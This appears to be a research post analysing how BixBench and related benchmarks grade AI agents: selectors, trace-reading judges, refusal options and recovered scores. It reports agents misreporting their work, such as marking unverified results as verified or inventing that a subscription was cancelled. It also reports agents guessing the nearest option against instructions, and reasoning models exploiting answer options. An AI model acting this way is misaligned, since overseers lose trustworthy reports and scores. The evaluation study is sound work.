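| GPT-5.2 | Pasted in | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Table of contents | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Pasted in | 73.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Table of contents | 80.0% | 91.2% | 89.0% | 64.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Table of contents | 86.9% | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.2% |

The biggest losses come from simulations that never produced the right value. The table of contents lowered scores at a later step, when the agents chose an answer. This was especially true of GPT-5.2, which computed the keyed value almost as often as before but answered with it less often. The agents did not open the report and instead used their own, more precise file. In one run, GPT-5.1's file gave an acidity of 2.75065. The correct option was 2.751, but the agent cut off the extra digits and chose 2.750. Telling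 the agents to round correctly did not help, but when they were told to answer from the report, all three GPT models chose the keyed value in about 99% of the runs where they had computed it.

Someone looking only at final answers would have seen accuracy drop without knowing why, and might not have noticed a problem with GPT-5.4. With the table of contents, GPT-5.4 computed the right value more often but used it less often, and its accuracy over all runs hardly changed.

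Across the Claude and GPT agents, 5% to 31% of correct numerical answers were unsupported, meaning the keyed value had never reached the agent. In most of these cases, the agent picked the nearest option, although it had been instructed to fix the simulation instead when its result matched no option.

A second experiment allows a rough check. The researchers stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation on 131 questions and had it continue three times from that point, without being able to simulate again. With the report pasted in, it answered correctly in 280 of 393 attempts. The report contained the keyed value for 84 of the questions, or 252 attempts, and GPT-5.2 got 93.7% of those right, or about 236. The other correct answers, about 44, came from the 141 attempts in which the report did not contain the keyed value, a success rate of 31%, compared with the 25% expected from blind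 guessing. They make up about 16% of all correct answers, a share that is probably higher than in normal use because the agent couldn't correct its simulation.

A human expert took 75 of the questions with an extra option for "no match or don't know", which the agents did not have. The expert answered 60 correctly and 2 incorrectly, and chose the extra option for the other 13. One expert is a small sample, but the result suggests that a refusal option would separate some guesses from supported answers, at least when the answerer is willing to use it.

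These results only partly apply to BixBench. The PHREEQC agents saw the options and chose one themselves. A BixBench agent never sees the options, but the selector can still pick the one nearest to the agent's answer. The unsupported point then comes from converting the answer into an option instead of from the agent's own answer.

Checking support is also much easier with PHREEQC. The simulator is deterministic, and the researchers could search for values such as 2.751. When they read 58 numerical runs by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones in 52. A typical BixBench notebook would be harder to check. One question has the options 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a program searching for the correct answer, 7, would find that digit in many places in the notebook. Someone would have to check that the 7 came from the right calculation.

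### Accidentally right answers and lucky fixes

*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) used artificial tasks to separate support from correctness more cleanly. Qwen3-32B, an open model, received a table of five candidates and had to decide whether exactly one qualified. One important entry was missing. The instructions said that a missing entry meant "unknown", and the model could look up the value with a single tool call.

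Each table had two hidden versions, and the missing entry made the model's likely answer correct in one and wrong in the other. The model could not tell which version it had without looking up the entry, so any answer it gave without checking was unsupported in both. A program could detect an unsupported answer without the answer key by trying each possible value of the missing entry and seeing whether the correct answer changed.

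In 64 cases where the model needed the missing entry, it gave 21 unsupported answers, of which ten were wrong and 11 were right by accident. A grader who checked only correctness would have given the model 54 out of 64, while one who also required support would have given it 43. When Bronder's program looked up the entry and passed it to the model, the model corrected all ten wrong answers and kept the 11 right ones.

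The near-even split between right and wrong follows from the paired design, so it doesn't tell us how often unsupported answers are right in ordinary work. The rate of unsupported answers also varies a lot between setups. In a larger experiment, the same Qwen setup gave 33 unsupported answers in 512 responses, and a setup with Google's Gemma 4 gave none. In BixBench too, we can ask whether an answer has support without knowing whether it is correct. An agent that fails to load the data for strain 99 and still reports an overlap of 42.5% lacks support for its answer, as Qwen did when it named a candidate without checking. But Bronder's tables had one missing entry with a few possible values, while in a real analysis someone first has to work out which files and steps the answer depends on.

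Evidence from programming is less direct. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, studied 1,136 runs in which a coding agent's fix for a real software bug passed the tests. Their program labelled each step as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. It then compared the run with other successful runs on the same task and scored how complete and orderly it was. They called the 122 lowest-scoring runs, or 10.7%, "lucky passes", and sorted them into five groups:

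| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent made repeated, poorly planned attempts until one worked | 42 |
| The agent made a partial fix, and the tests missed the gap | 41 |
| The agent made a quick fix and did not verify it | 19 |
| The agent took an unusual but valid approach | 15 |
| The agent explored for a long time without focus | 5 |

Only some of these resemble an unsupported answer. The partial and unverified fixes come closest, and together they account for 60 runs, about 5% of all passing runs. An agent that succeeds after many clumsy attempts may still have a sound fix, with passing tests to support it. The 15 unusual approaches weren't poor work. The overall figure also depends on the researchers' cutoff, which was the score that best separated passing from failing runs in an earlier sample.

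*AGENTLENS* therefore shows that success can hide large differences in how agents work. The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. The paper doesn't estimate how many correct answers in data analysis lack support. It also gives a reason for caution about judging process, because a score based on familiar routes can penalise a good but unusual one, and biologists often have several defensible methods. The 41 partial fixes also weaken Phylo's contrast between biology and software, because they show that bad code can fail silently too.

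### When the selector finishes the agent's work

The main objection to the original BixBench protocol is that it gives the selector the evidence but, as Weidener and colleagues describe it, does not instruct the selector to check whether the notebook supports what the agent said. The selector may instead look for the best answer to the question, as when it credits the 0.425 in the notebook to an agent that reported 27.0%.

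The score then measures the agent and the selector together. Replacing the selector with a more capable model could raise the score even if the agent's notebooks and responses stayed the same. The benchmark is supposed to measure the agent's ability to analyse data, which includes finding overlooked numbers and working out which of two conflicting results is right. If the selector did this, the agent would get credit for the selector's work.

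Figures from Zhang and colleagues suggest how often this could happen. With the report pasted in, GPT-5.2 saw the keyed value but still gave a wrong answer on about 3% of the numerical questions (0.650 × 0.966 × 0.047). With the table of contents, it did so on about 10% (0.625 × 0.907 × 0.176). If a selector read the trace and recovered all of these answers, the supported scores would rise from 59.8% to 62.8% and from 46.7% to 56.7%. The gap between the two conditions would shrink from 13.1 points to 6.1, so the score would hide more than half of a real difference in the agent's answers. No selector would recover every case, and BixBench notebooks may contain more or fewer of them.

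As with the 27.0% run, whether this is a fault depends on what the score is meant to measure. GPT-5.2 ran the right simulation about equally often in both conditions, so the smaller gap measures its analysis more accurately but hides a real failure in its answers.

Other agents also leave useful evidence unused. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in long agent runs, 68 runs (72%) contained evidence against the agent's mistake before the mistake had visible consequences. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 runs no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, assigned to verify results, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. A selector reading such a trace could see evidence that the agent didn't report. It could not always use that evidence to choose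 the correct option, though, because showing that one answer is wrong often doesn't show which is right.

Withholding the notebook gives the selector much less material to work with, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, as the questions about the odds ratio and the BCG vaccine show.

### Asking whether the trace supports the answer

Those who favor showing the notebook can reply that the selector needs a better instruction, such as an explicit question about whether the trace supports the answer.

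That question has to be about whether the trace supports the agent's own answer, not the option the selector chose. Suppose the agent reported 27.0%, but the selector chose 42.5% because it found 0.425 in the notebook. The trace does support 42.5%, so a check of the chosen option would still give the agent credit for a figure it didn't report. A check of the agent's own answer should catch this, because the notebook doesn't support 27.0% as the answer. It would also catch the run in which the agent reported 42.5% without loading the data.

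The remaining problem is whether a model can answer the question reliably. Mohammadi (2026) tested something close to this in *trajectory-judge*, using a simulated customer-support desk. A script handled each request correctly, and a program then copied the runs and put one error in each copy. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the final reply was identical to the one in the correct run. In such a run, an agent might issue a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. Mohammadi measured how often a judge flagged the faulty runs and subtracted how often it flagged the correct originals. A result of 1 means the judge separated them perfectly, and 0 means it could not tell them apart.

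A judge that saw only the final response necessarily scored 0 on these 200 faults, because the response text was the same. A judge that saw every step but was told to report a fault only if the response gave it a reason to scored 0.69. When told to check each step, it scored 1.00. Showing the steps helped even without that instruction, and adding it let the judge catch subtler faults, such as looking up the wrong kind of record. These results support showing the judge the executed analysis to catch errors in the steps.

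The result for claims in the reply was much worse. In another 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure correctly and then added an invented promise, such as saying that it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. These runs are the closest match to an unsupported BixBench answer. The judge that checked every step scored 0.18. It caught one of the four invented sentences every time and the other three just once in 42 runs, even though its instructions included the rule that a reply must assert only what the records support. Mohammadi did not try asking the judge a separate question about the reply alone, which might have worked better. The judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a small model by current standards, and four sentences are a narrow test.

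*AgentLTL* (2026), a study of whether agents follow procedures, comes closer to the question that BixBench would need to ask. DeepSeek-V4-Pro received a question, the agent's answer and the full record of its tool use, and judged whether the record supported every factual claim in the answer. It approved 6.4% of 1,917 answers, while a rule-based check approved 20.9%. The two agreed on 77.6% of the answers, mostly rejections, but with approval rates this low they would have agreed on about 75% by chance.

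*AgentLTL* interprets this to mean that the judge applied the rule-based check and then demanded more. The totals don't fit that explanation. If the two methods agreed on 77.6% of answers, only about 2.5% can have passed both, so the judge must have approved many answers that the rules rejected. We can't tell from this which method was more accurate. Asking about "every factual claim" may also be too strict for BixBench, where what matters is whether the notebook supports one reported value.

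A correct answer may distract the judge from errors in the trace. In the essay-title example from *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, many of the tested judges were given the trace and asked to find errors, but reported none. The researchers suspected that the correct answer had influenced them. Several versions of GPT-5.4 found the unsupported claim, as did Claude and DeepSeek with an added checking method called DRIFT, so a stronger model or a more careful procedure can help.

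Breaking the question into smaller ones gives moderately good results. In *OpenComputer* (2026), which tests agents on desktop software, a judge went through a checklist for each task, picked out the steps in the trace likely to contain evidence for each item and examined the screenshots. Its verdicts matched human verdicts on 95 of 120 tasks, compared with 113 for a program that inspected the software's final state. The judge disagreed with people on about one task in five even with explicit questions and access to the trace, so a support question on BixBench would need its own comparison with human verdicts before its answers could count towards a score.

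## How much of the score comes from the conversion itself

Whether or not the selector has the notebook, it sometimes picks the correct option for an answer that the judge marked wrong, so an agent can score higher in multiple choice than in open response. If many points arise this way, the multiple-choice score is a poor guide to the agent's analysis. Published totals are enough for a first estimate of their number.

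### The recovered share

Let A be the open-response score and M the multiple-choice score, both as fractions of all questions. Suppose the selector picks the correct option for every answer that the judge marked correct. Those answers contribute A to the multiple-choice score. The other answers make up 1 − A of the total, and they earn points only if the selector maps them to the correct option anyway. If it does this for a fraction r of them, then

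M = A + (1 − A) × r,

and solving for r gives

r = (M − A) / (1 − A).

This fraction r is the recovered share: of the answers that the judge marked wrong, the part that the selector turns into points.

Weidener and colleagues report 48.8% in open response and 64.4% in multiple choice without a refusal option, so

r = (0.644 − 0.488) / (1 − 0.488) ≈ 0.30.

The judge marked 100 of the agent's 205 answers correct and 105 wrong. With a refusal option, the selector turned 13 of the wrong answers into points, for a score of 55.1% and a recovered share of about 12%. Without that option, it turned 32 of them into points.

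The formula works only if the conversion loses no correct answers. That is true here, since the paper's appendix shows the selector choosing the correct option for all 100 answers. It may not be true elsewhere, because Molfese and colleagues found that language models make systematic errors when they read free text. If the selector loses some correct answers, the true recovered share is higher than the formula suggests, because some recovered answers offset the lost ones.

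The appendix also shows what happened to the 105 wrong answers.

| Judge's verdict | Selector's choice when it could refuse | Questions | Points when it could not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct option | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | Correct option | 13 | 13 |
| Wrong | Distractor | 25 | 0 |
| Wrong | Refusal | 67 | 19 |

Most of the 13 answers in the second row were near misses. Nine were numbers within 4% of the correct value or range, such as 268 patients instead of 267. At least one is harder to explain. The agent gave the density of certain DNA sites on a zebra finch chromosome as about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the selector chose the correct range, around 1 × 10⁻⁷, although two distractors were closer.

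The last row accounts for the whole difference between the two multiple-choice scores. When the selector could no longer refuse, it got 19 of the 67 questions right (28%). Random guessing among four options would have got about 17 right.

### A higher share on the corrected questions

For its eleven runs on BixBench-Verified-50, bio-xyz counts 392 of 550 answers correct in open response, 468 in multiple choice with refusal and 495 without. The recovered share without refusal is

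r = (495 − 392) / (550 − 392) = 103 / 158 ≈ 0.65,

and with refusal it is 76/158, or about 48%. Both are far higher than in the January 2026 paper.

Because the runs repeat the same questions, the 158 wrong answers could all come from as few as 15 of them. If the agent makes the same near miss every time, a single question adds eleven recovered answers. If the evidence were worth only 15 independent questions, the standard error of r would be

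√(0.65 × 0.35 / 15) ≈ 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

The recovered share would still be well above 25%, but we couldn't tell whether it was closer to 50% or 80%. It also depends on how many correct answers we assume the selector loses. If it lost 5% of them, the recovered share without refusal would be about 78%.

It is also unclear which protocol produced these scores. bio-xyz says that its program uses "copied BixBench judge/option-selector logic", which could mean the original protocol or the response-only version from bio-xyz's own paper. The selector may therefore have been given the notebook, in which case some of the 103 recovered answers could come from correct values there.

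### Comparing the recovered share with guessing

With four options, blind guessing would recover 25% of the wrong answers. For Weidener and colleagues' agent, that would be about 26 of the 105, compared with the 32 that the selector recovered. The number of lucky guesses would have a standard deviation of about 4.4 questions, so guessing could easily produce 32.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, use a formula that makes the same allowance for guessing. For questions with k options, they define exploitation as

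E = (M − 1/k) − A × (k − 1)/k.

Substituting the expression for M gives

E = (1 − A) × (r − 1/k),

so exploitation is the share of questions that the agent missed, multiplied by how far the recovered share exceeds chance. For the January 2026 scores without refusal, E is 2.8 percentage points. For the Verified-50 runs, it is 11.5. The raw gains from open response to multiple choice looked similar, at 15.6 and 18.7 points, but guessing can explain most of the first and less than half of the second.

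Blind guessing may be too low a bar, since a selector can also use the question and the options. *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement* (Jin, Tanno and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoRefine, a method that decides when a model should rethink its answer, and tests it on the 205 BixBench questions without giving the models any data or analysis. The paper's baseline methods pool 32 attempts per question. Qwen3-32B got 38.5% right, or about 79 questions, when it had to choose one of the four options, which is too far above 25% to be luck. When it could also choose "Insufficient information", its score fell to 3.4%, or about seven questions.

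If a selector could guess that well on the 105 questions the agent missed, it would recover about 40 of them, more than the 32 it did recover. In principle, the selector could have gained all the extra points without using any information from the agent's response. This fits the launch results, where forced-choice scores were close to a baseline that Rodriques and colleagues used to measure recall alone.

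But the comparison doesn't show that the selector earned its points this way. The questions the agent missed are not a random sample of BixBench, and their options may be harder to guess. The selector was also a different model from Qwen3-32B, and it tried to match an existing answer, while Qwen3-32B tried to answer each question. A wrong answer can also lead the selector away from the correct option, as it probably did in the 25 cases where the selector chose a distractor even though it could refuse.

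An average near 25% can also combine very different cases. In the table above, the selector recovered all 13 answers in one row, none of the 25 in the next and 28% of the 67 in the last. A direct test would be to give the selector the same questions and options with a blank response, then compare its choices on the 105 misses. Weidener and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Near misses and strict grading

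The most obvious source of recovered answers is the selector's tendency to match a number to the closest option, which can give credit for answers that are far off. One BixBench question asks for a count of microRNAs and offers 0, 25, 49 and 175, with 49 correct. A selector that always picked the closest number would give full credit for any answer from 38 to 111, even though 111 is more than twice the correct count.

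Weidener and colleagues' selector did not always follow this rule. In the capsule on bacterial strains, the agent answered 436 genes, and the selector chose 512 although the correct option, 397, was closer. In another capsule, the agent gave the proportion of genes in a pathway as 8/512. When forced to choose, the selector picked the correct option, 8/49, which is about ten times as large, probably because the numerators matched.

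Strict open grading also raises the recovered share. In one capsule on evolutionary trees, the agent answered 0.050128 to two questions. The judge accepted this when the reference answer was 0.0501 but rejected it when the reference answer was 0.05. The selector chose the correct option both times, so the conversion fixed a grading error and the extra point was deserved.

K-Dense's results on BixBench-Verified-50 contain similar cases. K-Dense lists the five questions that its agent missed in open response. For each question, the table adds the option that a selector would choose if it always picked the one closest to the agent's answer. The distractors come from the earlier version of BixBench, on the assumption that Phylo replaced only the correct option when it changed an answer.

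| Question | Reference answer | K-Dense's answer | Closest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio for a group of genes | 5.81 | 5.831 | Correct |
| Ratio of two mutation types | 2.68 | 2.56 | Distractor, 2.45 |
| Variance explained by one component | 55–56% | 56.47% | Correct |
| Gene with the strongest negative correlation | CDKN1A | CCND1 | Distractor, CCND1 |
| p-value for animal and fungal genes | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | Correct |

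The selector would recover three of the five, or 60%. This is close to the 65% from bio-xyz's runs on the same questions, though five cases are too few to read much into the match.

The three recovered answers don't deserve equal credit. The first missed only because the verifier required the exact text "5.81", and the third was just outside the accepted range. But the second, a p-value, was more than two million times too large, and K-Dense itself counts it as a substantive miss. It would earn the point only because the closest distractor, around 10⁻²², was even further away. The answer 2.56 was much nearer to its reference, but it would lose the point because the distractor 2.45 was 0.01 closer to it than the reference was.

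The variance question may help explain why the recovered share was lower on the full benchmark. Weidener and colleagues' agent also answered 56.47%, but the reference answer at the time was 88–89%. The judge marked it wrong, and the selector chose 50–51%, the closest option. When a reference answer is faulty, a good analysis can produce a number too far from it for closest-number matching to help. After Phylo changed the reference to 55–56%, the same answer was just outside the correct range, close enough for a selector to recover it.

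### One analysis, two different outcomes

The underspecified question about the percentage of microRNAs belongs to capsule Bix-30, which comes from a study of 175 microRNAs in patients with myotonic dystrophy, a muscle disease. As Weidener and colleagues note, the original researchers stressed that the effects were modest and depended on how they handled the samples and the statistics.

A companion question asks for the number of microRNAs instead of the percentage. The reference answers are 49 and 28%, which agree, since 49 is 28% of 175. The agent answered 64 and 36%, which nearly agree, since 36% of 175 is 63. The agent therefore seems to have made one consistent set of analytical choices that led to a higher count.

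The judge marked both answers wrong. For the count, the selector refused to choose when it could, and when forced it chose 49, the correct option. For the percentage, it chose the distractor 35% in both formats. The agent got a point for the count but not for the percentage, although both answers probably came from the same analysis, because only the percentage's list had a distractor near the agent's answer.

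The extra point for the count is defensible if 64 is a reasonable result under a different convention, since the judge was then too harsh and the selector partly corrected for it. But the selector would have treated 64 the same way if it had come from a bug, because the response doesn't show how the agent got that number. A selector with the notebook could check this, but it would still need criteria for which conventions are acceptable.

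Weidener and colleagues conclude that BixBench may partly measure agreement with an analyst's unstated conventions, and they recommend accepting answers that differ only by a defensible choice. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* describes a similar problem in other biology benchmarks built on messy historical data, where two agents may choose different but equally defensible cutoffs. The option list hides this problem without fixing it, because the selector picks the correct option for an answer based on a different convention only when the distractors happen to be far enough away.

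### Clues in the options

The options can also reveal the answer by how they look. One BixBench question offers these four p-values:

- 9.8765 × 10⁻²³
- 3.1415 × 10⁻⁹
- 7.6968 × 10⁻⁵⁴
- 1.2345 × 10⁻¹²

Three of the options have digits that count down, count up or match the start of pi, and the remaining one is correct. Another question has the options 2.3456, 0.9876, 1.8921 and 1.2345, and the correct answer, 1.8921, is again the only number without an obvious pattern. The language model that drafted the BixBench questions may have invented these distractors too.

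These two clues did not affect the recovered share in the January 2026 paper, because the agent's open answers were already correct. In a third case, the correct option was −30.4551 and the distractors were −38.789, −15.6789 and −22.1234. The agent's answer was wrong, and the forced selector chose −22.1234, so the clue did not lead it to the correct option. The clues exist, but there is no direct evidence that this selector used them.

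On other benchmarks, the options alone can help a model find the correct answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options and a chance score of 10%. A language model wrote the extra distractors in MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that model-written options make such shortcuts more common.

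A BixBench selector has had no such training. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% from the options alone when the researchers asked it to choose without training it first. The trained model's score therefore shows that the options contain clues, but it overstates how much an untrained selector would benefit from them.

Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, showing them the options before reasoning, after reasoning or not at all. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they saw none. Picking the option closest to a free-form answer explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. In the rest, the model presumably used the options in other ways, such as testing each one or eliminating the implausible ones.

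BixBench avoids the most direct form of this problem because the agent never sees the options. Raman and colleagues found that multiple choice remained a good guide to free-form performance when models did all their reasoning before the options appeared. This result depends on the model then choosing an option without further reasoning. In BixBench, a separate model chooses, and if it reasons first, it can work backward from the options itself. Weidener and colleagues required a constrained output format but don't say whether their selector reasoned first.

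Harder distractors do not reliably fix the problem. After adjusting for the number of options, reasoning models gained more from the options in MMLU-Pro than other models gained from the supposedly easier ones in MMLU. The later conference version, *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, adds that the wrong option a model picks often misrepresents its actual mistake. The same could happen in BixBench. When an agent answers 48.9% and a forced selector chooses 29.8%, a reader of the multiple-choice results would look for an error leading to 29.8% that the agent never made.

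### Agreement with a direct check

Chandak and colleagues also measured how well multiple choice agrees with a direct check of free-form answers. They used hard problems from MATH, a set of competition math questions whose answers a program can verify. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and about 0 when it is no better than chance.

| Way of grading Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement with the program (π) |
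|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Each option judged separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Small model comparing the response with the reference answer | 0.97 |

About 85% of the scoring errors in ordinary multiple choice were points given for questions that the model could not answer in free form. The small model in the last row (1.7 billion parameters) does the same job as the open-response judge in BixBench, so the result supports using open response as the main score.

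We can apply the same measure to the scores from the January 2026 paper. Agreement between the judge's verdicts and the forced multiple-choice results has a π of about 0.68, which rises to about 0.87 with a refusal option. Both values are much higher than 0.26, as we would expect when the agent doesn't see the options. In every disagreement, the selector gave points for an answer that the judge had rejected. The judge is the standard here, although some of its verdicts were too strict.

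Answer options can also clarify a question by showing what kind of answer is expected, such as a broad range or a value to two decimal places. When Chandak and colleagues adapted MMLU-Pro and another benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, for free-form answers, they had to drop more than half the questions because many were too vague without the options or had more than one correct answer. In BixBench, only the selector gets the options. It can use them to see that 0.050128 should count as 0.05, but they come too late to help an agent that misunderstood the question, because it has already finished its analysis.

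### What a refusal means

The meaning of a refusal depends on who chooses it and what they have seen. A BixBench agent never gets the refusal option, so it can express doubt only in its response, for example by writing that the data can't settle the question.

With response-only selection, a refusal mostly means that the response doesn't fit any option. In most of the 67 refusals in Weidener and colleagues' appendix, the agent had given a definite answer, such as 161 genes or an odds ratio of 0.8359, and may have been confident in it. The selector can't check whether the data were sufficient, because it has neither the data nor the analysis.

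With trace-conditioned selection, the selector may refuse because a file failed to load, the agent never ran the necessary test, or two results conflict. It may also refuse because it can't interpret a long notebook. These refusals are closer to judgements about evidence than refusals based only on the final response, but they are still the selector's judgements, and the benchmark records them as if the agent had failed to answer.

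The question about "all 5 trees" shows how this can go wrong. Weidener and colleagues report consistently correct answers in repeated runs, but in the run listed in their appendix, the agent replied that it could not determine the answer from the data. That is reasonable, because the question doesn't identify the trees. Given this reply, the selector chose the refusal option, which scored zero. Without that option, it chose 12 instead of the correct 19 and also scored zero. Neither format could give the agent credit for noticing the problem with the question.

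The fall from 38.5% to 3.4% that Jin and colleagues describe as severe over-refusal needs a similar reading. The questions ask about particular datasets, and the model had no data. "Insufficient information" is the right answer when someone asks for the odds ratio in a study you haven't seen. A model that refused on all 205 questions would have scored zero, even though refusing was sensible.

Their method raised Qwen3-32B's score to 16.3% and that of a smaller DeepSeek model to 23.4%, partly by removing the refusal option on later attempts and telling the model to commit to an answer. In their example, about BCG vaccination and COVID-19 severity, three of the first four attempts ended in "Unsure". After the stronger instruction, the method accepted four answers, B, C, D and D, so the correct answer, D, won the vote. Jin and colleagues see this as recovering knowledge that excessive caution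 had hidden, but answers spread over three options look at least as much like guessing. They also trained the method on attempts at the same 205 questions, so the gains may not carry over to new ones.

### Why voting lowered scores

A majority vote normally helps when the correct answer is the most common one. A simple example shows how accumulating refusals, which Rodriques and colleagues suspected at launch, can make voting lower the score. Suppose that on a certain question, each run leads to a refusal 60% of the time and to the correct option 40% of the time. These figures are invented. A single run earns the point 40% of the time. With three runs, the correct option needs at least two votes, which happens with probability

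3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 0.35.

With nine runs, the probability falls to about 27%, and it approaches zero as the number of runs grows. A correct answer that appears in 40% of runs is outvoted because refusals are more common. Wrong answers are often split among several distractors, so they are less likely to outvote the correct option.

Without a refusal option, voting can instead raise the score. Mirror Physics reports a 2.8-point gain for Axon. This is weak evidence because the gain is about as large as the uncertainty in the score without voting, but we would expect voting to help an agent that usually gets the right answer.

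### Does the refusal option measure caution?

Weidener and colleagues object that the score with refusal may partly measure risk aversion, and the scoring rule strengthens their objection. A wrong answer and a refusal both score zero, so a selector gets the highest expected score by never refusing. Refusals lower the score, but the score doesn't show whether the selector was right to be unsure. With response-only selection, the caution is the selector's rather than the agent's, so a developer could raise the score by switching to a selector that refuses less often, without changing the agent.

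Reporting the refusals separately would answer much of this objection. The UK AI Security Institute's version of *LAB-Bench*, another biology test with the same kind of refusal option, reports three figures: accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly; coverage, the share the model did not refuse; and precision, the share of non-refused questions it answered correctly.

In the January 2026 run with refusal, accuracy was 55.1%. The selector committed to an option on 138 of the 205 questions (67% coverage) and was right on 113 of those (82% precision). A selector that always commits and is right a little more than half the time could have the same accuracy. Coverage and precision distinguish the two cases, but they still measure the agent and the selector together.

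Another remedy is to subtract a third of a point for each wrong choice, so that a blind guess among four options gains nothing on average. With refusal, the selector made 25 wrong choices, and the score becomes

(113 − 25/3) / 205 ≈ 51.1%.

Without refusal, it made 73 wrong choices, and the score becomes

(132 − 73/3) / 205 ≈ 52.5%.

The gap between the two formats shrinks from 9.3 percentage points to 1.4, and both scores are within four points of the 48.8% open-response score.

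## Whether seeing the agent's work makes a judge more accurate

The case for giving a judge the notebook depends on more evidence leading to fewer mistakes. The most direct test of this, *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), used written reasoning instead of notebooks. The same models judged the same answers with and without the reasoning behind them. The reasoning generally made weak judges worse at spotting wrong answers. It helped some strong judges on factual questions, but mainly when a small model had written the reasoning.

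### The same answers with and without the reasoning

Tu and colleagues sampled 500 questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions (short factual questions), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). For each question, one model (the generator) wrote out its reasoning and then an answer. Ten judges, ranging from Qwen3-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.5, replied "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if they were not. They had no reference answer and did not reason before replying. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, determined which answers were correct by comparing them with the references.

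The study uses four measures:

- Alignment is how often the judge's verdict matches the truth.
- Pass rate is how often the judge accepts an answer.
- Overconfidence is how often it accepts a wrong answer.
- Conservativeness is how often it rejects a correct answer.

The paper defines the last two as shares of the wrong and the correct answers, but the figures in its tables are shares of all answers. If A is the share of answers that are correct, O is overconfidence and C is conservativeness, then

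alignment = 1 − O − C

pass rate = A + O − C.

On Natural Questions, only 23.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct. The table shows how four judges did on these answers, without and then with the reasoning. The last two columns convert overconfidence into a share of the wrong answers and conservativeness into a share of the correct ones.

| Judge | Alignment | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
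|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 74.0% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

All seven judges that Tu and colleagues class as weak became less accurate when they saw the generator's reasoning. In one example, the question was who the girl is in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". The generator placed the song on the wrong album, then gave a consistent explanation about a woman who had nothing to do with the video. Tu and colleagues suggest that weak judges accept such answers because the reasoning is coherent after the early error.

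Claude's 8.2-point gain combines two large changes. With the reasoning, it accepted far fewer wrong answers, but its conservativeness rose from 2.2% to 10.2% of all answers, which means that it rejected almost half of the correct ones. This trade paid off because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong. In BixBench, the agent that Weidener and colleagues tested got 48.8% right in open response. If Claude made errors at the same rates on a set like that, seeing the reasoning would change its alignment by

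0.512 × 21.1 − 0.488 × 34.5 ≈ −6 percentage points,

where 21.1 is the fall in the percentage of wrong answers accepted and 34.5 is the rise in the percentage of correct answers rejected. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3.1 gives a gain of about 3 points. Error rates on trivia won't carry over exactly to bioinformatics, but the calculation shows that a judge can gain on one set of answers and lose on another without changing how it judges.

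Some of Claude's rejections may be more reasonable than they look. "Uncertain" covers both "this is wrong" and "I can't tell", so it works partly like a refusal option. Tu and colleagues also point out that a correct answer can follow from flawed reasoning. Their measures count rejecting such an answer as an error, but it might be the right decision in a benchmark meant to reward sound analysis. Nobody labelled the reasoning, so we don't know how many of the rejected answers were correct but poorly reasoned.

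### Why leniency can look like accuracy

On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B, a weak judge, became much worse at catching errors when it saw the reasoning, even though its alignment rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. Of the 30 wrong answers, it accepted 12 without the reasoning and 26 with it. Its alignment rose because it accepted 99.0% of all answers when it saw the reasoning, and 94% of the answers were correct. A judge that accepted every answer would have scored 94.0%.

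The same could happen when someone checks a BixBench judge on a recent agent. If the agent gets more than 80% of the questions right, as Bioinfoysis does, a judge that accepts whatever it reads will agree with the answer key most of the time.

To remove this effect, Tu and colleagues made a smaller set from MATH-500 with 70 correct and 70 wrong answers, all generated by Qwen3-8B. The table converts their percentages into numbers of answers, again first without the reasoning and then with it.

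| Judge | Alignment | Wrong answers accepted (of 70) | Correct answers rejected (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9% → 57.9% | 37 → 59 | 8 → 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0% → 56.4% | 24 → 61 | 4 → 0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 52.9% → 63.6% | 52 → 49 | 14 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58.6% → 56.4% | 58 → 61 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.7% → 90.0% | 1 → 6 | 5 → 8 |
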